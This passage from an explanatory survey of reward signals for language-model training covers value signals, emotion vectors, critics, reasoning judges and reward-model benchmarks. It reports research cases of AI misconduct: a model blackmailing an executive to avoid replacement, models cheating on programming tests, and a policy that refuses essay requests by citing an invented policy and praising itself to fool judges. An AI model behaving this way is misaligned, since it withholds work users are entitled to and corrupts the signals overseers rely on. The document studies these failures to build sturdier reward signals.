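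Later skin-response measurements have given the somatic marker hypothesis little support. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) recorded both skin responses and players' knowledge of the task, and found that good play followed knowledge rather than a difference in skin response between the decks. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023) used a different choice task, and its skin measurements didn't support the hypothesis either.

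The card game is therefore weak evidence that feelings come before knowledge, but it doesn't show that people need to deliberate. Maia and McClelland point out that a player who can report a deck's average may not have used that knowledge when choosing. Neither side disputes that some patients could say which decks were bad and still picked from them. So a person's correct judgment can fail to influence their choice. Reinforcement learning has no such gap because the training algorithm uses the score directly to update the policy.

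### Command or evidence

If emotions do work like a value signal, the signal could be a command or an evaluation. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) compares these two accounts of valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling. According to imperativism, pain amounts to the command "less of this!" and pleasure to "more of this!". According to evaluativism, which Carruthers defends, valence represents how good or bad something is for the creature, much as a rough sense of number represents how many things there are.

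Carruthers argues that valence must at least represent value, because it could not help creatures choose or learn unless it carried information about what is good for them. When an apple tastes better than expected, the difference raises the value that the brain stores for apples. (The temporal-difference error updates a critic's value estimates in the same way.) Once valence represents value, he thinks, there is nothing left for a command to explain. He adds that a command to have less of an experience should make people look away from a gruesome accident, but they stare. He also argues that the brain networks that carry valence are not the ones that plan actions. This last argument is weaker, because it assumes that a command would have to be located near the networks that plan movement.

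Philosophers who defend imperativism reply that it directly explains why feelings move us to act. They also point to moods such as depression, which seem bad without being about anything in particular. Carruthers answers that feelings can motivate indirectly, by influencing decisions, and that the world in general looks flat to a depressed person.

Developers face a similar choice, except that they can decide it. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the reward as a command, so the policy shifts towards whatever scores well. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2017, called inverse reward design, in which the system treats the reward it receives as evidence about what the developers wanted. In the notation used earlier, with $\tilde r$ for the proxy and $r^*$ for the intended objective, Bayes' rule gives

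$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r) \propto P(\tilde r \mid r^*)\,P(r^*).$$

The term $P(\tilde r \mid r^*)$ is the probability that developers who wanted $r^*$ would have chosen $\tilde r$, given the situations they had in mind at the time.

Suppose the developers tested their reward only on questions from healthy adults, for whom a short, direct answer about ibuprofen is best. Someone with kidney disease then asks about ibuprofen, and the reward scores the short answer 10 and a cautious one 6. The developers may want short answers for everyone, which would make these scores right. Or they may want them only for healthy people, which would make the short answer worth −20 and leave the cautious one at 6. The test results are consistent with both aims. If both are equally likely, the short answer is worth −5 on average. A system that treats the reward as evidence of what the developers want therefore gives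 the cautious answer, while one that simply maximizes the reward gives the short one.

However, somebody has to specify the possible aims and how likely each one is, which is hard for anything as open-ended as a good medical answer. Some methods implement part of this approach. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the low end of its distribution of possible scores, which penalises answers whose score is uncertain. A KL penalty also has a Bayesian reading, in which the original policy is a prior belief and $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the weight of new evidence. But a point of reward has the same weight for every answer, including answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

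### Emotion representations in a language model

Language models contain something that resembles valence. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write about 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and recorded its activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The vectors differed most along a dimension from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and the emotions' positions on it closely matched people's ratings of the same emotions (a correlation of 0.81).

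In one test, a user mentions taking Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain and asks for advice. As the researchers raised the stated dose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. They measured both just before the model began its reply, so the vectors reflected the danger without any written reasoning. The quick signal was clearly informative here, although recognising a huge dose of a common drug is fairly easy.

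The vectors also influence choices. The researchers had the model choose between two activities at a time, from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. They then steered the model by adding an emotion vector to its activations while it read some of the options. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these changes would raise an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50% to 77%, or lower it to 15%.

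*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, describes a fictional scenario in which the model learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of tests, though the released version rarely does. Increasing "desperate" activation made blackmail more common, and increasing "calm" activation made it rarer. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the highest and lowest rates as 72% and 0%. Steering towards "desperate" also made the model cheat more on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

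In one such task, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt and subsided once a cheating solution passed the tests. A critic trained on the test results would have moved in the opposite direction, giving low values after the failures and a high value after the pass. If the vector does track prospects, it tracked the prospect of passing the tests, not of solving the problem. The steering results show that these activations affect what the model prefers and does, but not that they predict what will turn out well.

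Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions" and says that they don't show whether the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross think even that term goes too far. They argue that emotions narrow attention, speed up decisions and temporarily change motivation, and that a network that does the same fixed computation on every pass does none of this. In their view, the vectors are learned concepts of emotions. They may be right about the term, but a concept of fear that becomes more active when a dose is dangerous is just as informative whatever it is called.

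### What one pass may be unable to compute

A one-pass scorer sends the text through a fixed number of layers, however long or difficult the text is. It can do many calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. This makes it better suited to problems that split into independent parts, such as checking an answer for twenty warning signs, than to long calculations in which each line depends on the one before.

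Shan and colleagues apply this to critics. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps, even if the steps have to come one after another. Earlier work that they cite proves that a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, can solve in one pass only problems in a class called TC⁰, which covers calculations of a fixed depth. Some problems in P are widely assumed to lie outside TC⁰. Other earlier work shows how to turn any problem in P into a decision task, so that finding the correct values amounts to solving the problem. If the assumption holds, there are value functions that no one-pass critic can compute, however many parameters it has. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit, because each word the critic writes becomes input to another pass. With enough written steps, a transformer can solve any problem in P.

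When Patel suggested that the value of a half-finished attempt may be hard to learn, Sutskever answered that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. His answer doesn't address the argument here, which is about what a single pass can represent, however well it is trained. The argument isn't an objection to learned value functions in general, though, because a critic that reasons in writing is also built with deep learning.

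The argument shows that some tasks are beyond every one-pass critic, but not that ordinary maths problems or medical questions are among them. It also concerns exact values, when a rough estimate may be enough. Working out who will win from a chess position can take an enormous search, yet counting the pieces often gives a good idea. The result applies as problems grow without limit, and a large network might handle every length that occurs in practice. The value in question is also the one under the best possible policy, whereas a critic in training predicts how the current policy will do. Critics that reason have limits too, since the guarantee requires reasoning that grows with the problem, and Shan and colleagues capped theirs at 1,024 tokens.

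### Critics that reason before they score

The experiment where Shan and colleagues' one-pass critics gained little from size tested whether this limit matters in practice. They estimated the true success rates by having the fixed policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, finish each of 14,190 partial maths solutions 16 times. They trained critics of each of the five sizes ten times, using different random seeds.

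The alternative, a generative critic, writes an analysis of the partial solution and then gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and average success rate, along with an instruction to judge the policy's ability from the work so far. The critic was trained first on sample analyses written by GPT-5, then by reinforcement learning with the reward $1-(r-\hat v)^2$, where $\hat v$ is its prediction on a scale from 0 to 1 and $r$ is the actual result. Generative critics had lower errors than one-pass critics at every size, improved as they grew and varied less between runs. On the two-candidate test, the generative critic was right 71% of the time, which gives about 0.13 bits of information, four times as much as the one-pass critic. With eight candidates, it found the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the one-pass critic.

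The advantage was larger on unfamiliar problems:

| Problems | Squared error, one pass | Squared error, reasoning first | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training problems | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH-500 (easier maths) | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 (harder maths) | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

On familiar problems, the difference is fairly small: the one-pass critic is typically off by about 26 percentage points and the generative one by about 23. Li and colleagues reduced a one-pass critic's error by a similar amount just by training it on fewer positions. They used other models and data, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but part of the gap may come from how developers usually train one-pass critics and not from the single pass. The results on unfamiliar problems are better evidence that reasoning helps. A policy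 keeps changing during training, so its critic regularly has to score work unlike the work it was trained on.

Reasoning did not make up for a lack of training, however. When GPT-5 wrote an analysis and then estimated the success rate, its squared error was 0.129, about twice that of the trained one-pass critic. GPT-5 is much better at maths than the critic, but it had not learned how often this policy makes mistakes or recovers from them. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model that became the critic had an error of 0.299, which is worse than always answering "50%", since that gives an error of at most 0.25. A quick score learned from many outcomes can therefore be more informative than a careful analysis by a model without that training.

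Better predictions led to a slightly better policy. After training with the generative critic, the policy averaged 51.9% on six maths tests, compared with 50.4% with a one-pass critic and 50.2% with GRPO. The generative critic had only one run, and two more runs with the one-pass critic reached 51.2% and 50.9%, so the real advantage may be about one point. Every method had the same number of training steps, but Shan and colleagues estimate that the generative critic needed about twice as much total compute as the one-pass critic and 4.5 times as much as GRPO.

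Most of that computation goes to scoring each answer at many points, up to about 33 in a long one. Shan and colleagues calculate that scoring only five points would reduce the computation for a training step from 3.8 times GRPO's to 2.1 times, but they leave finding the best trade-off to future work.

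## Having the judge reason before it scores

When Shan and colleagues had critics write an analysis before predicting success, accuracy improved most on unfamiliar problems. A reasoning judge is a language model that applies the same idea to finished answers. It reads a question and one or more answers, writes an assessment, and then gives a grade or chooses an answer.

### Building a reasoning judge

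The simplest reasoning judge is an ordinary language model with a suitable prompt. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a prompt that asks for a whole-number grade from 0 to 9. The judge is supposed to check first whether the answer does precisely what the user asked, and only then consider helpfulness, accuracy, detail and harmlessness. The prompt also includes a warning that some answers may be written to trick the judge and should count as very poor. Given an answer about ibuprofen, the judge might note the warning about blood pressure, add up the suggested doses, find no mention of the kidneys and give the answer a 5.

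Developers usually train the judge further, starting with imitation. A stronger model grades many answers, and the judge learns to reproduce both its reasoning and its grades, a process called distillation. Reinforcement learning follows. The judge assesses answers whose grades are already known and earns

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81},$$

where $s$ is the known grade, $\hat s$ is the judge's grade and 81 is the largest possible squared error. A 7 for an answer that deserves a 5 earns 0.95, and a 9 for an answer that deserves a 0 earns nothing. An invalid grade earns −1. The formula ignores the reasoning, so any reasoning that leads to the right grade gets full reward. Liu and colleagues found that this stage mainly fixed the format. After imitation alone, 5–10% of the judge's outputs were malformed, for example because they repeated themselves without stopping, and reinforcement cut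 this to under 1%.

Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, used reinforcement learning to train judges on pairs of answers with known preferences. Their method, Branch-and-Rethink, has two turns. In the first, the judge picks a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and sketches possible problems with each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers with those problems in mind and chooses one. The judge loses 10 points for a wrong choice and 100 for a malformed output. Without the format penalty, it learned to skip the reasoning and give only its choice, so training for correct verdicts doesn't guarantee that a judge will reason. Accuracy fell when the researchers added a third and a fourth turn, and they suspect that the judge had begun to invent faults.

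### Turning a verdict into a reward

A whole-number grade is a coarse reward, because several answers to the same question may all get a 7 and leave the policy nothing to learn from. Liu and colleagues therefore used the probabilities that the judge gives to each possible grade just before it writes one. The reward is the expected score,

$$\sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x).$$

Suppose the judge's most likely grade for each of two ibuprofen answers is 7, with a probability of 0.6. For the first answer, the judge gives a probability of 0.3 to an 8 and 0.1 to a 6, so the expected score is 7.2. For the second, those two probabilities are swapped, so the expected score is 6.8. Using expected scores lets the policy learn from the difference between the two answers.

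A judge that compares answers doesn't give them grades, so an answer's reward can be the share of the policy's other answers to the same question that it beats. This takes many more verdicts than grading each answer, because eight answers form 28 pairs. Liu and colleagues report that training with such a judge took about six times as long as training with one that grades answers one at a time.

### Accuracy on fixed tests

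Researchers usually compare judges on fixed sets of answers where the better one is known. Jiao and colleagues used three such benchmarks and also measured how long each model took per case on two H100 chips:

| Model | Reasoning | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B parameters | None | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 0.25 |
| RM-R1, 32B | One turn | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 10.3 |
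| Branch-and-Rethink, 8B | Two turns | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 | 9.5 |
| Branch-and-Rethink, 14B | Two turns | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | 15.9 |

Reasoning made the biggest difference on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small content errors and ignores superficial style. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a leading scalar model of 2024 scored only 46.6% on the hardest part of this benchmark, where guessing gives 50%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasoned before judging, scored 78.9%.

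The table leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of scalar models trained on 26 million preference pairs. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that the family's best version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 92.8 on RM-Bench. It averaged 85.6 over three benchmarks, compared with 86.2 for the paper's own 27-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 for a version of RM-R1. The two papers report different RM-Bench scores for INF-ORM (70.9 and 75.4), so their figures aren't fully comparable. But Skywork-Reward-V2's lead over Branch-and-Rethink is larger than that discrepancy, so a scalar model can do very well on these tests if it has enough good data.

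To isolate the effect of reasoning, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, trained a scalar model and a reasoning judge from the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same 43,000 examples. On new examples from the same datasets, the scalar model reproduced the known rankings better, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67 against 0.59 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). The judge did better on RM-Bench, which was unfamiliar to both, scoring 81.3% against 75.7%. On PPE Correctness, another unfamiliar benchmark, the judge was slightly worse overall. It was much better there on maths (85.6% against 76.1%) but no better than chance on code. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little. Still, reasoning seems to help most when the judge can work out the answer and its training examples offer little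 guidance.

Rubrics don't reliably improve a judge either. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter judge trained to use rubrics scored 56.5 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark without a rubric and 51.3 with one it wrote itself.

### What happened when policies trained against the judges

A fixed test can't include the new answers that a policy produces as it trains. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested whether reasoning judges also stay reliable when a policy trains against them. They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as a gold judge, meaning that its grades stood in for the intended objective, so they could measure the smaller judges' errors.

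The gold judge graded answers to a wide range of requests, which gave about 164,000 training examples. The researchers used these to train judges based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The judges that did not reason had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, and the reasoning judges had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion. Each judge then supplied the reward for three policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The policies were trained on about 117,000 new requests for up to 1,200 steps, which took around 120 hours. During this training, the gold judge graded their answers to 1,000 further requests.

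With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the decline and let gold scores peak higher, but neither a KL penalty nor even the 14-billion-parameter judge prevented the decline. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) similarly found, in small experiments with non-reasoning judges, that policies fooled the more accurate judges less deeply.

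With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. When the researchers read the answers, they saw that the rising scores did not mean reasoning had solved the problem.

One request was for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The Llama policy, trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, refused. It wrote that platform policy forbade writing text, added a line that appeared to mark the end of its response, and then praised the refusal as correct and well explained. It then invented a policy banning essays, personal development plans and advice on habits. In its reasoning, the gold judge treated the invented policy as real and concluded that the answer deserved a 9. The researchers checked more than 100 of this policy's answers by hand and found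 the same strategy throughout. On the ibuprofen question, a policy like this might write that the rules forbid discussing painkillers and then praise its own refusal as cautious.

The judge's prompt already included instructions to look for such tricks and clearly marked where the answer began and ended. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still failed to catch it.

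The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model in the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing questions, between OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), but only 39.1% on its hard technical questions. A second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on the creative-writing questions and 86.2% on the technical ones. It had learned to add to the user's request requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own. The policies built on the two Qwen models scored much lower on the benchmark.

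These results make it hard to call the reasoning judges robust. When a policy exploited a non-reasoning judge, its gold score fell, so a developer who checked with the gold judge would have noticed. The policies trained against the stronger reasoning judges exploited both the training judge and the gold judge, so they scored well on every automatic measure even though a user who wanted an essay got nothing.

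### Which parts of the design mattered

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what had caused the difference. They measured agreement with the gold judge using Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
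| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement only | 85.1 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement | 89.3 | Rose |

Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test didn't predict how training would turn out. The 14-billion-parameter judge didn't reason, but it was given a rubric that the gold judge had written for each request, and it agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did. Yet only the policies trained with the reasoning judge kept gaining gold score, so the rubrics didn't make up for the lack of reasoning.

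Reasoning alone wasn't enough either. The two judges trained only by reinforcement learning wrote out their reasoning, but they weren't trained on the gold judge's reasoning, and policies exploited them much as they exploited the non-reasoning judges. Qwen3-4B, used as a judge without further training, also reasoned before grading but produced very little improvement.

The length of the reasoning also mattered. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate shorter reasoning from the gold judge, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982. Agreement fell from 89.3 with full reasoning to 86.0 with medium and 79.9 with short. Policies severely exploited the short-reasoning judge. The medium-reasoning judge produced better policies, though their gold scores were lower on average than those of policies trained with the full-reasoning judge. The judge's size mattered as well. Policies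 trained against the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still lost gold score, though less than those trained against the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential, and that detailed supervision may matter more than final grades. Their results also fit a less encouraging explanation. A judge that learns only from grades will make some mistakes that the gold judge doesn't, and when the model being trained exploits one, the gold judge gives it a lower score. A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also copy its mistakes, including its trust in invented policies, so the model can exploit both judges at once. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need people, or a checker without the same weakness, to grade the models' answers throughout training. GPT-4.1 would be unsuitable because the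 same kind of trick worked on it.

### Why better ranking may not give a better reward

The way a judge's verdict is converted into a number can also waste the judge's accuracy. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained scalar reward models and reasoning judges on the same 40,500 human comparisons. The judges also learned from the raters' written explanations. They ranked answers much better than the scalar models did, but this advantage almost disappeared when the judges supplied the reward for training a policy.

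The usual method has the judge compare each new answer with a reference answer, normally the one the policy considers most likely. The reward is the probability that the judge prefers the new answer. Wang and colleagues point out that the judge's written reasoning usually settles the verdict, so this probability moves close to 0 or 1 and hides finer differences. They also note that it measures how sure the judge is rather than how much better the answer is. Suppose one ibuprofen answer only corrects a spelling mistake in the reference, while another adds the missing kidney warning but runs a little long. The judge may be 99% sure that the first is an improvement and 90% sure about the second, so the spelling correction earns the higher reward.

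Their alternative uses only the verdicts. An answer's reward is the number of other answers to the same question that it beats or, in another version, the number of fixed reference answers that it beats. The judge can also repeat each comparison and take a majority vote. If the verdicts form a cycle, the method drops those with the least support. The results for a Llama policy with 8-billion-parameter reward models were:

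| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 42.0 |
| Judge's probability | 35.8 | 41.2 |
| Wins against the policy's other answers | 38.7 | 46.4 |
| Wins against reference answers | 39.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins against reference answers, eight votes each | 41.3 | 48.6 |

On AlpacaEval 2, an AI judge compares chat answers, so a policy might score higher by exploiting the judge's preferences without giving better answers. MATH-500 uses maths questions with known answers, so the similar gain there suggests that the policy really improved. But training used only 7,500 prompts, and a policy might still learn to exploit the reward in a longer run.

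Wang and colleagues are only partly right that counting wins also reflects how much better one answer is than another. If eight answers have a consistent ranking, they always earn from 7 wins down to 0, whether they are nearly identical or very different. Comparing each answer with reference answers avoids this, because two similar answers will usually beat the same references.

They also present using reference answers as the method that needs less compute, but that depends on the number of answers, references and votes. Comparing 16 answers with one another takes at most 120 verdicts, while comparing each with eight reference answers takes 128, or 1,024 with eight votes per comparison.

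### Reasoning only on uncertain cases

Reasoning judges are slow. In tests by Jiao and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter scalar model took 0.015 seconds per case, while their own 8-billion-parameter judge took 9.5 seconds, more than 600 times as long. At those speeds, scoring StepFun's 4,096 answers per training round one at a time would take about a minute with the scalar model and nearly 11 hours with the judge. Jiao and colleagues point out that training can continue while the judge works, which hides the delay but doesn't reduce the computation. Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight GPUs each to train a policy and four more to run the reasoning judge.

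One compromise is to score most cases quickly and send only the doubtful ones to a reasoning judge. Xu and colleagues do this with a fast model that reads two answers together and predicts the difference in their rewards. These differences are enough to compute each answer's advantage.

Deciding which cases are doubtful is hard. Raters may be evenly split over two ibuprofen answers that differ only in tone, and more reasoning won't resolve a matter of taste. But if the question concerns a drug that rarely appears in the fast model's training data, a stronger judge may well get the answer right. Xu and colleagues therefore use the fast model's internal representation of a pair to measure how far the pair is from the training data, and send it to the judge when this distance is large. With the same number of calls to the judge, this method beat sending pairs at random, both on benchmarks and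 in training a policy.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) warns against using the gap between two scores to measure a judge's uncertainty. The gap takes no extra computation to obtain, but a narrow one may only mean that the question is hard. The researchers had a limited number of calls to a better evaluator. Choosing which cases to send it by score gap captured 5% of the possible improvement, while asking the judge to state confidence intervals and sending the cases with the widest ones captured 26%.

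In *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model instead gives five quick answers and reasons at length only if fewer than four agree. On a set of maths problems, 58% needed no long reasoning. The average time fell from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds and computation fell by about a third, while accuracy rose from 75.2% to 78.4%. But agreement is a weak safeguard against a policy that exploits the judge. If an invented rule leads the model to one wrong quick answer, it will probably lead to the same answer all five times, and the case will never reach the slower stage.

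### Reading a score from the reasoning

Another compromise keeps the reasoning but replaces the written grade with a scalar score. Lee and colleagues propose LatentRM, in which one model writes a rubric and assesses each answer against it. A scalar model then reads the question, the answers and this assessment, and gives each answer a score with as many decimal places as needed.

The two models train together. For each example, the first model writes eight assessments. The scalar model learns to predict the known ranking, and an assessment gets a higher reward when the scalar model, given that assessment, assigns the ranking a higher probability. The first model therefore learns to write assessments that help the scalar model predict the ranking, even if its own written grades are wrong.

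LatentRM scored 82.8% on RM-Bench and 72.1% on PPE Correctness, better than either the scalar model or the reasoning judge trained on the same data. Each was then used to train a policy for 100 steps. An AI judge preferred the LatentRM policy's answers to the scalar model policy's 58.5% of the time, and to the reasoning judge policy's 51.5% of the time, which is close to even. 100 steps is also far fewer than it took for the policies in the experiment by Liu and colleagues to begin cheating.

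The scalar model could often recover the right ranking when the written grades were wrong. This improves accuracy but makes the reasoning less useful as an explanation, because an answer criticised in the assessment may not have received a low score. The method also saves no time, since it still requires writing the assessment.

### Choosing between them

A scalar reward model works better when training needs a very large number of scores and the developer has plenty of good comparisons on similar questions. It also suits qualities that a reader notices at once, such as tone. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on varied preferences and found that scalar models offered the best balance of accuracy and consistency. Judges that generate text did much worse on writing.

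A reasoning judge is worth the extra computation when the verdict depends on something it can work out, such as whether the doses in an ibuprofen answer add up to more than the daily limit. It also makes sense when questions differ from those in the available comparisons, or when the criteria change often. But the judge needs to be large enough and well trained, and the developer should check that it actually reasons before it answers.

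If the questions are known in advance, a developer can have a reasoning judge label a large set of answers and then train a scalar model on the labels. The judge doesn't need to run again, but the scalar model will learn its mistakes, and as the policy changes it may produce answers unlike the labeled ones.

Written reasoning can also expose a judge's mistakes, if someone reads it. The gold judge's assessment of the refused essay cited a policy that nobody had given it, and a person who knew the original prompt could have spotted this from a single example. A scalar model would have produced only a high score, with no reasoning to check.

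## Testing the signal before relying on it

Liu and colleagues found that a judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test did not predict how well it held up in training. Developers who want to predict how a signal will behave therefore need harder tests. The easiest tests use ordinary answers with existing labels. Harder ones alter the wording, search for inputs that the signal overrates, or train a policy against the signal on a small scale.

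### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

A held-out comparison is a pair of answers that the developer kept out of the reward model's training data. The reward model scores both answers, and its accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the better answer gets the higher score. Public benchmarks measure this accuracy on fixed sets of questions.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test than most. It has 1,865 questions, about 70% of them from real chatbot conversations not used in earlier benchmarks. Most questions come with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model passes only if it scores the good one highest. Random guessing would pass 25% of these questions. A reward model that ranks the good answer above any given bad one 90% of the time would pass about 73% of them if its mistakes were independent.

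The questions test factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic and following exact instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. Others have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the scores of right answers should differ less from one another than from those of wrong answers. If "red" scored much higher than the other colors, a policy might learn to say it every time. On factual questions, the benchmark partly measures agreement with other AI models, because two language models had to agree on whether each answer was accurate.

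To separate content from style, *RM-Bench* (2024) gives each question three correct and three incorrect answers. They come in three styles, which *AdaJudge* (2026) lists as short, long, and long with formatting. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per question. In the hard ones, the correct answer has the plainer style. For example, a short, correct answer about ibuprofen might be paired with a long one that uses headings and bullet points but gives the wrong daily limit.

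Scores have risen a great deal since 2024, when leading reward models did little better than chance when style could mislead them. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 that scores 96.0 overall and 93.5 on the hard comparisons. In the same paper, a 9-billion-parameter reward model given ordinary training on an older Skywork dataset scored 87.6 on the easy comparisons but 42.4 on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

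Top scores on RewardBench 2 have moved less. A Skywork model led with 84.1 in 2025, and *Skill-RM* reported 85.0 for its judge in June 2026, though a much larger version of that judge scored only 82.9. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes the original RewardBench as close to saturation, which means it can hardly separate the best models any more.

A model with a better average score can also be worse at a particular job. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compares a Skywork scalar model with a judge that uses learned rubrics. The scalar model averages 90.3 over three benchmarks, and the rubric judge averages 87.2. On the exact-instruction questions in RewardBench 2, however, the scalar model scores 64.1 and the rubric judge 81.9, while on safety the scalar model leads by 96.7 to 72.4. A developer whose users often set word limits or formats should care more about the exact-instruction scores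 than about the average.

### How well accuracy predicts results

Malik and colleagues checked whether their benchmark predicts how well reward models perform in use. They first had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to each question from seven other tests. Benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen answers.

Malik and colleagues then trained 17 policies with PPO, each using a different reward model. The benchmark was much less useful here. It could identify poor reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced clearly worse policies. This happened when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or were trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient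 for training a good policy. They advise developers to use a top-ranked reward model's training recipe with their own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished model.

Other studies have also found gaps between a reward model's benchmark score and the results of training with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results after training. *R-Align* (2026) studied reasoning judges that were 73% to 76% accurate on human comparisons. Their accuracy correlated only weakly (0.37) with the quality of the resulting policies, while a stricter measure that also checks the judge's reasoning correlated strongly (0.95). A judge that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason may get the next one wrong.

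Ordinary accuracy also gives every wrong ranking the same weight. Mixing up two answers that the policy will never write doesn't harm training, but if the reward model ranks a dangerous answer first, training may make that answer common. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adjusts accuracy for the harm each error would do in training. The adjusted measures usually predict training results better, though sometimes still weakly.

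### How a tiny average error can ruin a policy

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a reward model should be judged by the true reward the trained policy earns, not by its error on the original policy's answers, because training changes which answers the policy writes. The two measures can give very different results.

Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, and that 999 out of every 1,000 answers to the ibuprofen question deserve 0.5 and get exactly 0.5 from the reward model. The remaining answer cites an invented guideline that declares ibuprofen safe for everyone. It deserves 0 and gets 1. The average error is 0.001, which looks excellent. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so the same reward model leads to very different results depending on how a developer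 uses it:

| Use of the reward model | Share of dangerous answers | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| Picking the best of 16 answers | 1.6% | 0.49 |
| Training with $\beta = 0.1$ | 13% | 0.44 |
| Training with $\beta = 0.05$ | 96% | 0.02 |
| Training to the limit with no penalty | 100% | 0 |

This may be part of why benchmark scores predicted best-of-16 results so much better than training results. A set of 16 ordinary answers rarely includes the one bad case, but training can make it the usual answer.

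A larger test would help only a little. Here an error rate of 0.1% was enough to ruin the policy, and a random sample of 1,000 answers would contain no dangerous ones 37% of the time. If a reward model makes no mistakes on such a sample, a developer can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 0.3%.

Making errors rarer reduces the damage. If only one answer in a million had the flaw, training with $\beta = 0.05$ would raise the share of flawed answers to about 2%. The accuracy a reward model needs to be safe therefore depends on how hard the developer optimises and how much the reward model overrates the answers it misjudges most.

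### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

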